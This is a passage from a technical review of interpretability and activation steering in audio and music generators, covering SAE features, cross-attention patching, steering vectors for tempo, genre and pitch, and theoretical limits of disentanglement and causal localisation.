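One of these baselines is not fully random, because training could move each decoder direction as long as its cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at or above 0.8. Each decoder direction could therefore gain a component of up to 0.6 in any direction perpendicular to its start, about 29 times the typical overlap between random directions in a space of that size. The rest of the SAE also continued to learn.

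The tests may also be unable to reliably distinguish good SAEs from poor ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that two standard scores got worse as an SAE trained, and that most scores could not reliably rank similar SAEs. This weakens the evidence both for and against the claim that trained SAEs learn more than partly random ones.

An SAE could also produce convincing features from a network with random weights, since even untrained units respond differently to different sounds. Neither Singh and colleagues nor Paek and colleagues tested for this by training an SAE on an untrained network.

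The natural alternative to an SAE for controlling output is a single direction computed from labelled examples. Verdini and colleagues used this method to change speaking rate. Koriagin and colleagues changed it with one SAE feature, stretching the speech in a clip from 3.96 seconds to 10.57 or shortening it to 2.75. The two studies used different models and measures, so they do not show which method is better. Staniszewski and colleagues include SAEs among the methods they compare for steering diffusion models.

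Aparin and colleagues compared SAE steering with a simpler steering vector on Whisper, a speech recogniser that sometimes reports speech in recordings that contain none. Steering 100 SAE features cut these false detections from 37% to about 11%, while the simpler vector cut them to about 22%. The word error rate on real speech was slightly higher with the SAE, at 5.5% against 5.3%, and tripling the SAE steering strength raised the rate to 98.4%. The false detection results favour the SAE, but the two methods used different steering strengths and derived their vectors from different data.

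SAEs are easier to justify for discovery than for control, because a probe needs labels and can only look for properties someone has already named. However, the number of "concepts" an SAE finds in a layer depends on the SAE's settings as well as the model. At layer 24 of the large MusicGen, the number of features that passed Singh and colleagues' filter rose from 4 to 412 when they increased both the dictionary size and k.

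The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights. Aparin and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs, each with 6,144 features, on HuBERT, another speech model, and counted the features in one SAE that had a close match in the other. The share was about 70% in layer 10 and 51% in the last layer, but only 7% in the first. Late layers therefore seem to have fairly stable features, while those found in early layers depend heavily on the starting weights.

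Even stable features may not correspond to single concepts. Aparin and colleagues had to remove 1,152 SAE features, about 19% of the total, to make the spoken letter "A" almost unrecognisable in the model's activations. The other vowels stayed recognisable until more than 27% had been removed, so the features do separate the vowels to some extent. In language models, removing a few dozen features can erase a concept. Aparin and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy and to the way speech spreads information over many acoustic cues.

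## Patching and steering inside text-to-music models

When a network spreads a property over many activations, recording them does not show which ones control the sound. Researchers who study text-to-music models therefore change activations during generation and measure the resulting music.

Text-to-music models leave few options besides patching and steering. In WaveGAN, 100 numbers determine the sound, but in a text-to-music model it depends on a prompt, random noise, and a network of dozens of layers that runs for many steps or tokens. Staniszewski and colleagues, for example, ran ACE-Step, a flow-matching transformer that generates whole songs, for 30 steps per clip. Rewriting the prompt is another option, but they point out that even a slightly different prompt produces an entirely different piece.

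### Holding the seed and the prompt fixed

A seed is a number that determines all the random draws in a run. With the same prompt, seed and activations, the model should produce the same sound twice. A steering experiment fixes the prompt and seed and changes only the activations. A patching experiment fixes the seed, changes one concept in the prompt, and then restores the original prompt's effect in one part of the network.

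In a diffusion model, the seed fixes the starting noise, and a small change to the activations can leave most of the piece intact. Reusing the seed is less helpful for comparing steered and unsteered versions from a token model. MusicGen draws 200 tokens for each second of music, and each draw depends on earlier ones. If steering changed each draw with a probability of 1%, the first second would stay identical in 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13% of runs. After the first changed token, the two versions can increasingly differ in ways unrelated to the steered attribute. Studies of MusicGen therefore compare averages over many prompts.

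### Activation patching in three diffusion models

Staniszewski and colleagues patched cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the music. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors c. Each cross-attention layer multiplies them by trained weights to get keys and values,

K = cW_K, V = cW_V.

Each time frame of the unfinished music supplies a query. The layer compares the queries Q with the keys and adds the values to each frame in proportion to the match:

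softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V W_O,

where d is the length of a key and W_O is another set of trained weights.

The researchers took captions from MusicCaps, a collection of music descriptions, and replaced the words for one concept in each, such as changing "female vocal" to "male vocal". The concepts covered vocal gender, tempo, mood, six instruments and three genres. The researchers used up to 256 prompt pairs per concept and eight seeds per prompt, which gave up to 2,048 clips per condition.

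For each pair of prompts, they generated music with the original prompt and saved the keys and values from every layer. They then generated music with the altered prompt, replacing one layer's keys and values with the saved ones, and repeated this for every layer. If patching layer 8 brings back the female voice while the other layers still receive "male", layer 8 has a strong influence on vocal gender.

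The impact score of a layer is

I = (s_patched − s_altered) / (s_original − s_altered),

where s is the similarity between the music and the name of the concept, according to CLAP for vocal gender and MuQ for everything else. If the altered prompt gives a similarity of 0.20, the original 0.40 and the patched run 0.30, the score is 0.5. Staniszewski and colleagues say that this normalisation keeps the score between 0 and 1. In fact, a patched run can score below the altered run or above the original one.

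They averaged the scores over concepts and looked for layers that reached 0.10.

| Model | Cross-attention layers | Layers reported | Highest average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM2 | 64 | 45–51 | 0.36 (layer 51), 0.33 (45), 0.15 (46) |
| Stable Audio Open | 24 | 12, 13, 14 | 0.51 (layer 13), 0.22 (12), 0.12 (14) |
| ACE-Step | 24 | 7, 8 | 0.49 (layer 8), 0.29 (7), 0.09 (6) |

High scores are especially concentrated in ACE-Step, where every layer outside 6, 7 and 8 scores below 0.04. AudioLDM2 fits this pattern less well. Only layers 45, 46 and 51 reach the threshold, and layers 47 and 48 score less than half of it, so the range "45–51" includes layers in the middle that fall below the threshold.

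The result for ACE-Step does not require hundreds of prompts. Random subsets of 34 pairs per concept gave the same two layers, although the top-ranked layer differed from the full result in about a third of the subsets. Even at that size, the experiment needs 70,720 clips and about 33 hours on one GPU.

Patching one layer at a time can still miss layers that have an effect only in combination. Restoring "violin" in one layer would reveal that layer's effect if it could introduce a violin by itself, even if another layer could do the same. But if two layers both had to receive the word, neither would score highly alone, and only patching them together would reveal their effect.

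### Where the prompt takes effect

The keys and values (K and V) depend on the prompt and trained weights but not on the music. The saved keys and values therefore carry over only the original run's prompt, and patching them amounts to giving one layer a different prompt from the others. The impact score measures how strongly the prompt at that layer affects the music.

This locates where the text takes effect, but the model may compute the resulting sound elsewhere. ACE-Step has 16 more cross-attention layers after layer 8, along with self-attention and feed-forward layers. Layer 8 might add a signal for "violin" to each frame, which later layers turn into the sound of a bow on a string. Staniszewski and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the self-attention or feed-forward layers. Copying the complete hidden state at different depths would better locate the computation, but it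 would also copy the melody and everything else in that state.

*Probing-Based Test-Time Steering of Music Diffusion Transformers* reports that adding probe directions to Stable Audio Open's intermediate activations has the strongest effect in early layers, whereas patching points to layers 12 to 14. These findings are compatible because a signal added early passes through more of the network. But the early-layer result was measured with probes, and adding a probe's weights to an activation raises that probe's output by construction. An independent audio-language model supported the results for suppressing concepts.

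AudioGenX also perturbs cross-attention, but it does so to score how much each word of a prompt contributes to a sound. It could identify "violin" as influential without showing which layer responds to the word.

### Building a steering vector

Patching swaps in activations from another run, while steering adds a vector to the current ones:

h′ = h + αv,

where h is an activation, v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. A negative α should reduce the property.

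The simplest way to build v is to take a mean difference. Facchiano, Strano and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Patching for Interpretable Steering in Music Generation*, ran MusicGen on 100 prompts for fast music and 100 for slow music, and subtracted the average activations:

v = μ_fast − μ_slow.

A second option is to train a linear probe and use its weights as v. The two vectors can differ, because a probe gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons.

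Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*, used a nonlinear predictor instead. They trained it to predict a musical property from activations, then computed the gradient gᵢ of its output for each of n examples. The matrix

M = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

summarises which directions the predictor responds to, and its leading eigenvector has the largest average squared response. A recursive feature machine rescales the activations with M, retrains the predictor and repeats, here for 15 rounds. If the predictor were linear with weights w, every gradient would equal w and the leading eigenvector would be w/‖w‖, the same direction as a linear probe. The matrix is the same for gᵢ and −gᵢ, so the researcher still needs the labels to know which way to push.

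A fourth option is to use SAE features. Staniszewski and colleagues selected features that were active for a concept but not for its opposite, then summed those features' decoder directions.

The same α can mean different things in different studies, partly because of classifier-free guidance. A model with guidance makes one prediction with the prompt, c, and one without it, u, and combines them as

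u + g(c − u),

where g is usually greater than 1. Staniszewski and colleagues steered only the prediction with the prompt and used g = 5, so a shift of δ in that prediction moves the result by 5δ. Facchiano and colleagues steered both. If both predictions shift by δ, the result moves by only δ.

### A few layers or all of them

Staniszewski and colleagues then tested whether steering works better in the layers that patching had identified. They steered ACE-Step on nine concepts, using 100 new prompts and 15 strengths in each direction. At each strength, they measured how much closer the music moved to the concept and used LPAPS to measure how much of the original it preserved. They scored each method by the area under the curve relating these two measurements. They limited each method's strength so that steering changed the music no more than switching to a prompt with the concept would.

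Activation steering was compared with several alternatives. Concept Sliders make small trained changes to the model's weights. FreeSliders add the difference between the model's predictions for two opposite prompts. Prompt switching changes the prompt partway through generation. AUSteer is a sparse form of activation steering that keeps only the coordinates where the two sets of runs differ most consistently.

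| Method | MuQ, all layers | MuQ, layers 7 and 8 | CLAP, all layers | CLAP, layers 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.075 | 0.104 | 0.046 | 0.065 |
| AUSteer | 0.081 | 0.096 | 0.058 | 0.063 |
| SAE features | not tested | 0.118 | not tested | 0.070 |
| Concept Sliders | 0.086 | 0.068 | 0.067 | 0.050 |
| FreeSliders | 0.079 | 0.080 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Prompt switching | 0.084 | 0.068 | 0.049 | 0.038 |

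Restricting the intervention to layers 7 and 8 helped both forms of activation steering but hurt Concept Sliders and prompt switching. SAE features came first on both measures, but the standard errors for MuQ are between 0.010 and 0.020, so the ranking of the top three methods is uncertain.

Some of the improvement for the mean difference may come from scaling. The researchers gave its vector the same length in every layer. In a layer where the prompts hardly differ, this magnifies a small, noisy difference to the size of the one in layer 8. AUSteer does not divide its changes equally among layers, and it gained less from the restriction (19% on MuQ, compared with 39% for the mean difference). Steering with each mean difference at its original length would show how much the scaling matters.

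Prediction and control also differed in the AUSteer results. The layers that best distinguished piano prompts from other prompts worked poorly for adding a piano. Of the coordinates AUSteer chose, 59% were in layer 22 and only 2.4% were in layers 7 and 8, yet restricting it to those two layers raised its piano score from 0.049 to 0.102.

Another test steered every layer except the ones patching had identified. The table gives the MuQ scores for the mean difference. Scores are comparable only within a model.

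| Concept | AudioLDM2, layers 45–51 | AudioLDM2, others | Stable Audio Open, layers 12–14 | Stable Audio Open, others | ACE-Step, layers 7–8 | ACE-Step, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.742 | 0.383 | 0.141 | −0.008 |
| Tempo | 0.300 | 0.201 | 0.323 | 0.183 | 0.111 | 0.059 |
| Mood | 0.089 | −0.130 | 0.119 | 0.034 | 0.049 | 0.036 |
| Female vocals | 0.304 | −0.045 | 0.153 | 0.030 | 0.029 | −0.002 |

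Staniszewski and colleagues call the selected layers a "semantic bottleneck" and say that the rest of the network cannot introduce a concept by itself. This holds for piano and female vocals in ACE-Step, where steering the other 22 layers has no effect on either. For tempo, however, steering the other layers is more than half as effective as steering the selected ones in all three models, and for piano in Stable Audio Open it is about half as effective.

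The listening study collected 1,279 ratings from 32 people for piano, female vocals and tempo. Listeners moved a slider through seven strengths and rated, from 1 to 5, how well the music took on the concept without losing its identity. The mean difference in layers 7 and 8 scored highest, at 3.32, followed by AUSteer in the same layers (3.24) and SAE features (3.22). In direct comparisons, listeners preferred the mean difference in layers 7 and 8 to the all-layer version by 47% to 15%, with the rest tied. Differences in audio quality and smoothness were small.

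The study supports local steering, but an average rating of 3.32 leaves much room for improvement. Only seven people finished all 15 trials, and the researchers left out Concept Sliders, the closest competitor on CLAP. People who rated their musical skill at 1 or 2 out of 5 gave localised FreeSliders 3.38, while those who rated themselves higher gave it 2.71.

Local steering also worked better than steering every layer when the researchers combined concepts, such as jazz with a slower tempo. A localised method performed best in each of the nine combinations, and in five of them that method was SAE features. Adding several vectors to every layer probably accumulates unwanted changes.

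### Tempo and brightness in MusicGen

Facchiano and colleagues worked with MusicGen-Melody, a version of MusicGen that places the prompt at the start of the token sequence. They added a mean difference in activations rather than copying activations between runs, although their paper's title refers to activation patching. They took the activations at the prompt's final token, so their vectors reflect how the model processes a description of fast music, not a recording of it.

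They first added each layer's vector during generation from 50 neutral prompts and found the strongest effects in layers 10 to 18. The vectors from these layers also point in similar directions. For the main test, they chose the layer 16 vector for tempo and the layer 10 vector for brightness. They added the chosen vector to every layer at every step, with a strength of 1.25, for 50 prompts not used to choose the settings.

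| Steering | Before | After | Fréchet Audio Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 134.5 BPM | 85.9 BPM | 6.76 |
| Faster | 134.5 BPM | 176.0 BPM | 4.64 |
| Brighter | 1,799 Hz centroid | 2,161 Hz centroid | 1.78 |
| Darker | 1,799 Hz centroid | 1,077 Hz centroid | 3.49 |

These effects are large, and testing on separate prompts makes them more convincing. Ten prompts per side were enough to produce a clear change in brightness.

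Fréchet Audio Distance compares the overall statistics of two sets of clips. It rose sharply at steering strengths above about 1.5, where the researchers report audible artefacts. The measure also responds to intended changes, since a set of slow pieces should differ from a set of faster ones. The score of 6.76 for slower music therefore reflects both damage to the audio and the intended change in tempo.

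The tempo vector probably contains more than tempo, because the slow and fast prompts also differ in mood and style. The slow prompts included "a restful choir piece", and the fast ones an "up-tempo R&B track". Facchiano and colleagues report tempo for the tempo vectors and the centroid for the brightness vectors, but not the reverse. Measuring both for both kinds of vector would show whether faster music also became brighter.

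If it did, a researcher could remove the overlap between the two vectors before steering. *Latent Space Disentanglement via Activation Steering for Interpretable Attribute Control* (2026) takes a similar approach to separating correlated attributes, but in a model that generates notes instead of audio.

### Notes, chords and scales

Zhao and colleagues steered MusicGen-large to control properties from music theory. They trained predictors of these properties on SynTheory, a collection of synthetic clips with exact labels, and steered 250 samples for each target, such as the note C. Adding the steering vectors equally to all 48 layers at every step damaged the sound, so they gave more weight to layers with accurate predictors and applied the vectors at a random 30% of steps.

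The table compares how well their predictors recognised each property in synthetic clips with how often steered music had the target property. A separate set of predictors judged the steered music.

| Property | Recognition, synthetic clips | Chance | Steered, strength 0.15 | Steered, strength 0.60 | Prompt alone | Prompt and steering, 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 0.850 | 0.083 | 0.231 | 0.824 | 0.436 | 0.952 |
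| Intervals | 0.975 | 0.083 | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.104 | 0.245 |
| Chords | 0.984 | 0.250 | 0.271 | 0.344 | 0.267 | 0.347 |
| Scales | 0.956 | 0.143 | 0.154 | 0.176 | 0.190 | 0.230 |
| Chord progressions | 0.943 | 0.053 | 0.070 | 0.114 | 0.065 | 0.129 |
| Time signatures | 0.900 | 0.125 | 0.172 | 0.245 | 0.139 | 0.267 |

Steering notes works well. The paper's abstract reports an increase in accuracy from 0.23 to 0.82, but 0.23 is the accuracy at the weakest steering setting rather than without any steering. Steering adds little for other properties, although the predictors recognise them almost perfectly in synthetic clips. The gap is clearest for scales, where recognition accuracy is 0.956 but steering accuracy is only 0.176.

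One possible reason for this gap is that the predictors average activations over time, so the resulting vectors may be unable to specify an ordered sequence, such as a chord progression. Another is that steering works better than the table suggests, because predictors trained on synthetic clips may fail to recognise scales in full musical arrangements.

Checks that do not use the predictors support the results for notes and chords. The target note had the most energy in 18.5% of clips at the weakest strength and 66.5% at the strongest, compared with 36.0% for the prompt alone. A chord detector found the target chord in 24.4% of clips at the weakest strength and 35.0% at the strongest.

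To measure tempo, Zhao and colleagues counted note onsets because they found that ordinary BPM detectors missed differences between their fast and slow music. Steering was much more effective at slowing music down than at speeding it up. Stronger steering towards slow music cut the onset rate from 26.2 to 18.7 a second, while stronger steering towards fast music raised it only from 30.5 to 31.7.

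The side effects of steering depend on the property. At the highest strength, CLAP similarity to the prompt was 0.303 for notes and 0.264 for time signatures, compared with 0.332 for unsteered music. Steering two properties together at that strength reduced it further, to about 0.13 for notes. The music followed the requested note 92% of the time but matched the prompt poorly.

In a listening test, 12 people gave clips a single rating for sound quality and how well they matched the requested property. With steering, the average rating rose from 57.1 to 72.9 for notes and from 55.8 to 73.4 for tempo. Because the rating combines both judgements, it is impossible to tell how much quality people would trade for control.

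### Instruments and genres

SMITIN (self-monitored inference-time intervention) is a 2025 method for adding instruments to music from MusicGen. It trains logistic regression probes on the outputs of attention layers and uses them to steer generation, according to *Genre Controlled Music Generation via Activation Steering* (Joe, Harshith and colleagues, 2025). Detecting an instrument is simpler than measuring a tempo, but a detector could mistake a similar timbre for the instrument, so SMITIN's steering also needs a check independent of its probes.

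Joe and colleagues extended the idea to genre in MusicGen-small. They trained linear probes on 900 ten-second clips each of rock, classical, electronic and jazz music. During generation they changed the residual stream to

h′ = (h + αr) / (1 + α),

where r is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. At α = 1, the result is half the original activation plus half of r. A fair control would halve the activation without adding anything.

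They measured the change in CLAP's score for the target genre and compared steering with a text prompt.

| Change of genre | Change in score, steering | Change in score, prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rock to classical | +0.108 | +0.096 |
| Classical to electronic | +0.206 | +0.128 |
| Electronic to jazz | −0.036 | −0.088 |
| Jazz to rock | +0.152 | +0.047 |

Steering did better than prompting in each case, but steering electronic music towards jazz lowered its CLAP score for jazz. The original electronic clips already scored about 0.34 for jazz, so CLAP may have been an unreliable measure for this pair.

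Twenty-four listeners chose which of two clips blended the genres better. Musicians preferred the steered clip in 74% to 81% of trials, depending on the pair of genres, and other listeners preferred it in 60% to 73%. Yet the prompts Joe and colleagues list describe only the target genre, such as "an upbeat electronic track". Such a prompt is a weak baseline for blending classical with electronic because it doesn't mention classical music.

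The researchers say that steering preserves features such as tempo and melody, but they do not measure either. Genres differ in both, so a successful change from classical to electronic music might have to alter them.

### Continuous control

Steering is most useful to musicians if its effect increases gradually with steering strength. Staniszewski and colleagues measured how evenly each method's effect changed by scaling it to run from 0 to 1 and taking the standard deviation of the changes between successive strengths. Equal changes score 0. With 15 changes, an effect that appeared all at once would score about 0.25. On MuQ, the mean difference scored 0.063 in layers 7 and 8 and 0.092 in all layers, while prompt switching scored 0.185.

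A smooth average can hide abrupt changes in individual pieces. If steering added a piano suddenly to each of 100 pieces, but at a different steering strength in each, the average amount of piano would still rise smoothly. The listening study is a better test because people moved the slider within one piece. Their average smoothness rating across all methods was 2.92 out of 5.

Some SAE steering methods have a threshold by design. A k-sparse autoencoder keeps only its k strongest features, so if the weakest of these has a strength of 0.8, raising an inactive feature to 0.5 has no effect, while raising it to 0.9 makes it active. Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, encountered this problem in a model that generates notes. They used a feedback controller that accumulates the difference between the target and the current output until the steering is strong enough to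 cross the threshold. This gave smoother changes in pitch and duration, and a 5% lower distance from reference music, than steering with a fixed strength. Staniszewski and colleagues avoid the threshold by adding the SAE's decoder directions directly to the model's activations.

Steering strength can also vary during a piece. Zhao and colleagues faded one note out while fading another in over 1,500 steps, about 30 seconds of music. Averaged over 500 pairs of notes, their predictor's probability for the first note fell as its probability for the second rose. The average prompt similarity was 0.250, well below the 0.332 of unsteered music, so even gradual steering made the music match its prompt less closely.

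## What a latent-to-output mapping shows about internal organisation

If moving a latent z changes the pitch of a model's output, the experiment shows that pitch depends on z in that model. It does not show that the model represents pitch in z, because the axes of the latent space may be arbitrary, and deliberately changing z may alter the sound through a route that the model does not use in ordinary generation.

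### The rotation argument

Consider two generators, A and B, each with two independent standard normal latents, z₁ and z₂. Model A sets pitch in semitones (60 is middle C) and loudness in decibels:

pitch = 60 + 5z₁,

loudness = −20 + 6z₂.

Model B first rotates the latents by 45 degrees,

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2,

and then applies the same formulas with u₁ in place of z₁ and u₂ in place of z₂.

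The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin, which rotation preserves. The values u₁ and u₂ are therefore also independent standard normals, and models A and B produce the same distribution of sounds. Yet raising z₁ by 1 in model A raises the pitch by five semitones and leaves the loudness unchanged, while in model B it raises the pitch by 3.5 semitones and lowers the loudness by 4.2 dB.

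A researcher who varied one coordinate at a time would call model A disentangled and model B entangled. But a training objective that depends only on the distribution of generated sounds has the same value for both models. Model B also need not be a larger network, because the weights of a linear first layer can include the rotation.

The two networks can be identical after that layer, so entangled latent coordinates do not imply an entangled decoder. In model B, raising z₁ and z₂ by the same amount changes only the pitch. A regression fitted to pitch would find this direction, which the coordinate-by-coordinate test misses.

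In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove that, for any two or more independent latents with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the latents' distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one.

Suppose an unsupervised method finds a representation that perfectly disentangles one generator's latents. Another generator can produce the same data from a transformed version of those latents, and the representation completely entangles the transformed latents. The method has access only to the data, so it cannot disentangle both generators' latents. Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data.

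They also trained more than 12,000 VAEs on seven image datasets, using six methods designed to encourage disentanglement and 50 random seeds for each setting. The method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the researchers attribute the rest to the seed. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a representation can count as disentangled by one score but not by another.

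### Uniform latents

WaveGAN draws each latent variable uniformly from −1 to 1, and rotating the latent space generally changes this distribution. For example, two such variables fill a square, which a 45-degree rotation turns into a diamond. The only linear transformations that map the square onto itself reorder the coordinates or flip their signs, without mixing them. A generator with any other rotation built into its first layer would produce a different distribution of sounds.

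The theorem still applies, because the transformation can be curved. Locatello and colleagues convert each coordinate to a standard normal variable, rotate, and convert back:

z′ = 2Φ(R Φ⁻¹((z + 1)/2)) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, applied to each coordinate, and R is the rotation. With the rotation from model B, the latent (0.5, 0) becomes about (0.37, −0.37). The new latents are again uniform and independent, but each depends on both of the old ones.

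WaveGAN's linear first layer cannot undo this curved transformation exactly, though several layers together might approximate it. The uniform prior and the limited network therefore make some axes easier to use than others. This makes it a little more plausible that a single WaveGAN coordinate has its own role, but that role may not match a feature people would name.

With binary codes, like those in Beguš and colleagues' sperm-whale generator, different mappings can likewise produce the same distribution of outputs. Suppose bits 0 and 1 are independent, each is on half the time, and the number of clicks depends on bit 1. In a second model, the number of clicks could depend on whether the two bits differ. They differ half the time, independently of bit 0, so the distribution of codas stays the same. The network that recovers the code from the sound could still recover both bits. But in the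 second model, switching on either bit with all the others at zero would change the number of clicks.

### Training is not neutral

Real training procedures favour some axes. A VAE's encoder normally adds independent noise to each coordinate, so its posterior has a diagonal covariance matrix. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) shows how this leads the model to favour particular axes.

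Suppose one unit of a pitch latent moves the decoder's output by 5, and one unit of a loudness latent moves it by 1 in a perpendicular direction. Noise with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ then adds an expected squared error of

25σ₁² + σ₂².

In a simplified form of the VAE's loss, a fixed KL penalty fixes the product σ₁σ₂ at some value c. The cheapest choice puts less noise on pitch than on loudness, and its error is 10c. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate moves the output by √13, and the error becomes

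13σ₁² + 13σ₂²,

which is at least 26c. The rotated model therefore loses 2.6 times as much to noise, and training favours the original axes.

If both latents moved the output by the same amount, rotating them would not change the error. Diagonal noise separates directions by how strongly they affect reconstruction, much as PCA would near each latent, regardless of their musical meaning. *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) reports that this kind of training recovers the PCA directions in a linear model.

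Rolínek and colleagues tested the explanation by giving the encoder a full covariance matrix, which restores the rotational symmetry. On images of simple shapes, the disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder. The scores run from 0 to 1, so even the better model was far from disentangled. The VAEs that Locatello and colleagues trained also used independent noise for each coordinate, but their scores depended heavily on the random seed.

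These experiments used images and synthetic data, and how well the results transfer to audio is uncertain. The proof assumes that each coordinate either carries precise information or collapses into noise. Many of RAVE's coordinates do collapse, but one with an average KL divergence of only 0.1 would have a posterior variance of about 0.82, which is far from precise. WaveGAN has no encoder, so this pressure does not apply to it.

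Extra information about the data can also determine the axes of the latent space. Nonlinear independent component analysis tries to recover independent sources from a nonlinear mixture. Locatello and colleagues note that the sources are generally not identifiable, but point to more recent results that use structure over time.

Changes over time can help distinguish the original latents from rotated versions of them. In a linear example, suppose that the pitch latent has variance 4 and the loudness latent has variance 1 in some passages. After a 45-degree rotation, the new coordinates have a covariance of −1.5 in those passages, so a method that requires independence within each kind of passage would reject the rotation. Nonlinear mixtures need more variation between passages, but recordings contain plenty of structure over time. The method would recover whichever factors vary independently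 within passages, which may not include pitch.

### Sufficient but not necessary

Even when the axes are settled, more than one part of a model may produce the same feature. Suppose a generator adds an [s] whenever z₁ or z₂ falls below −0.8, and both latents are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Each latent falls below −0.8 10% of the time, so [s] appears in 1 − 0.9² = 19% of outputs. Setting z₁ to −1 always produces [s], but setting it to 1 still leaves [s] in 10% of outputs because of z₂. A low z₁ is therefore sufficient for [s] but not necessary.

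Audio models show this kind of redundancy. In Beguš's WaveGAN, several variables could each make [s] more common when he set them to extreme enough values. In the text-to-music models that Staniszewski and colleagues studied, steering the layers outside the "bottleneck" could still change the tempo, with more than half the effect of steering the bottleneck layers.

### Where an edit works and where information is stored

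A successful edit also doesn't necessarily show where a model stores information. Suppose a transformer writes pitch into its residual stream at layer 8 and uses it at layer 12. A pitch vector added at layer 3 will reach layer 12 almost unchanged if the layers in between barely respond to it. Steering at layer 3 then works, even though the stream contains no pitch information there in an ordinary run.

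*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examines the common practice of checking a claim about location in a language model by editing the suggested component. The paper argues that a successful edit does not show that editing that component was necessary for the change, that it was the best place to edit, or that edits work better where the evidence for a location is stronger. The paper's researchers knew of no earlier work that had achieved better edits at other locations.

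Patching helped Staniszewski and colleagues choose where to steer activations in the audio model ACE-Step, but restricting a weight-editing method to the same layers made it less effective. Evidence about where a feature is located in a model may therefore be useful for one kind of edit and misleading for another.

### Patches that use a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how patching part of an activation can give a misleading result. For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, a and b. Coordinate a is −1 for a low note and 1 for a high note, but no later layer uses it. Later layers would raise the pitch if b increased, but b is 0 in every normal run. The model normally controls pitch elsewhere.

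Copying the activation's component along (1, 1)/√2 from the high note's run into the low note's run adds 1 to both coordinates, which changes the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The change in a has no effect, but b now has a value that never occurs in normal runs, and this raises the pitch. The direction therefore seems to control pitch, although the model never uses it to do so in normal runs.

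Patching a alone would not change the sound, because later layers do not use it, and neither would patching b alone, because b is 0 in both runs. Copying the whole activation would also leave the sound unchanged, so comparing partial and full patches can expose the illusion. Using a larger subspace does not necessarily prevent the illusion, because a researcher could add directions that hardly vary with pitch and get the same result.

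Patching along a direction has a reasonable defence, because many genuine directions also combine coordinates that later layers use with coordinates that they ignore. If both a and b went from −1 to 1 as the pitch rose, the same patch would change (−1, −1) to (1, 1), which is the normal activation for a high note. The patch would then work through the model's usual pathway. The defence therefore depends on whether b is dormant in normal runs, which recording its values would show.

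None of the audio studies discussed here reports this check. The patching experiments on text-to-music models replaced all of a layer's keys and values, so this form of the illusion does not arise in them. But a vector added in steering could act through a dormant coordinate, and so could a latent far outside the training range.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a stricter standard for claims about internal organisation. The researcher writes down a simple model of the computation and matches each of its variables to part of the network. Patching one of these parts is called an interchange intervention, and the simple model has to predict its effect. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy.

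Silberschein, Wei and Rott Shaham (2026), in *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable*, applied interchange interventions to Aria, a transformer that generates notes rather than audio. They cut off Bach chorales just before the final chord of a cadence and made a second version of each with one note lowered by a semitone. In major-key chorales, lowering the note reduced the share of continuations that resolved to the home chord from 87.5% to 51.4%.

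They then copied the last token's activation from the altered version into the original, one layer at a time. A patch counted as a success if the next note belonged only to the altered version's chord, and as a failure if it belonged only to the original's. Notes that fitted both chords or neither did not count. Patching layers 0 to 5 had little effect, and the effect grew from about layer 6 onwards.

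Some of that growth is inevitable, because the activation copied into the last layer determines the next note's probabilities whatever happened earlier. The layer where the effect begins is more informative. The experiment swaps the whole activation, so it tests whether a layer carries the effect of the altered note, but not whether the model represents harmony as a separate variable.

Silberschein and colleagues cite a study that used interchange interventions to examine how MusicGen combines instruments and genres, so the technique has already reached audio models. No published study seems to have tested a causal abstraction of pitch in an audio decoder. Such a test could start from the claim that the decoder computes pitch P separately from loudness L and timbre T:

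sound = S(P, L, T).

The researcher would choose a subspace of one layer as the candidate for P. Suppose one run produces an oboe at 220 Hz and −20 dB, and another produces a flute at 330 Hz and −12 dB. Copying the candidate subspace from the flute run into the oboe run should give an oboe at 330 Hz and −20 dB. If the output is a flute, the subspace also carries timbre. If the level rises to −12 dB, it also carries loudness. In a purely feedforward decoder, swapping an entire layer would fail this test because it would reproduce the flute run's output.

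The predictions need tolerances, such as half a semitone for pitch and 1 dB for level. Timbre is harder to judge, because a real oboe's spectrum changes with pitch. The two notes should also start together, since the decoder's activations vary over time.

The same experiment could test whether the decoder represents pitch with a single variable or with separate variables for octave and note name. The flute's 330 Hz is close to the E above middle C, and the oboe's 220 Hz is the A below middle C. If the variables are separate, swapping only the flute's octave into the oboe note should produce an A at 440 Hz, and swapping only its note name should produce an E at about 165 Hz. If no subspaces gave those results, the simpler single-variable account would be more plausible.

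A high score would not prove that the account is the only correct one. Two different subspaces might both score highly, especially if the researcher searched many, and a subspace could score highly because intervening on it activates a dormant pathway.

### Controls

Most studies of audio generators do not need to meet this full standard, but a few controls can support narrower claims.

| Control | Claim it supports | Use in audio so far |
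|---|---|---|
| Random directions of equal norm | The effect depends on the direction, not just the size of the push | Some studies of steering and diffusion editing |
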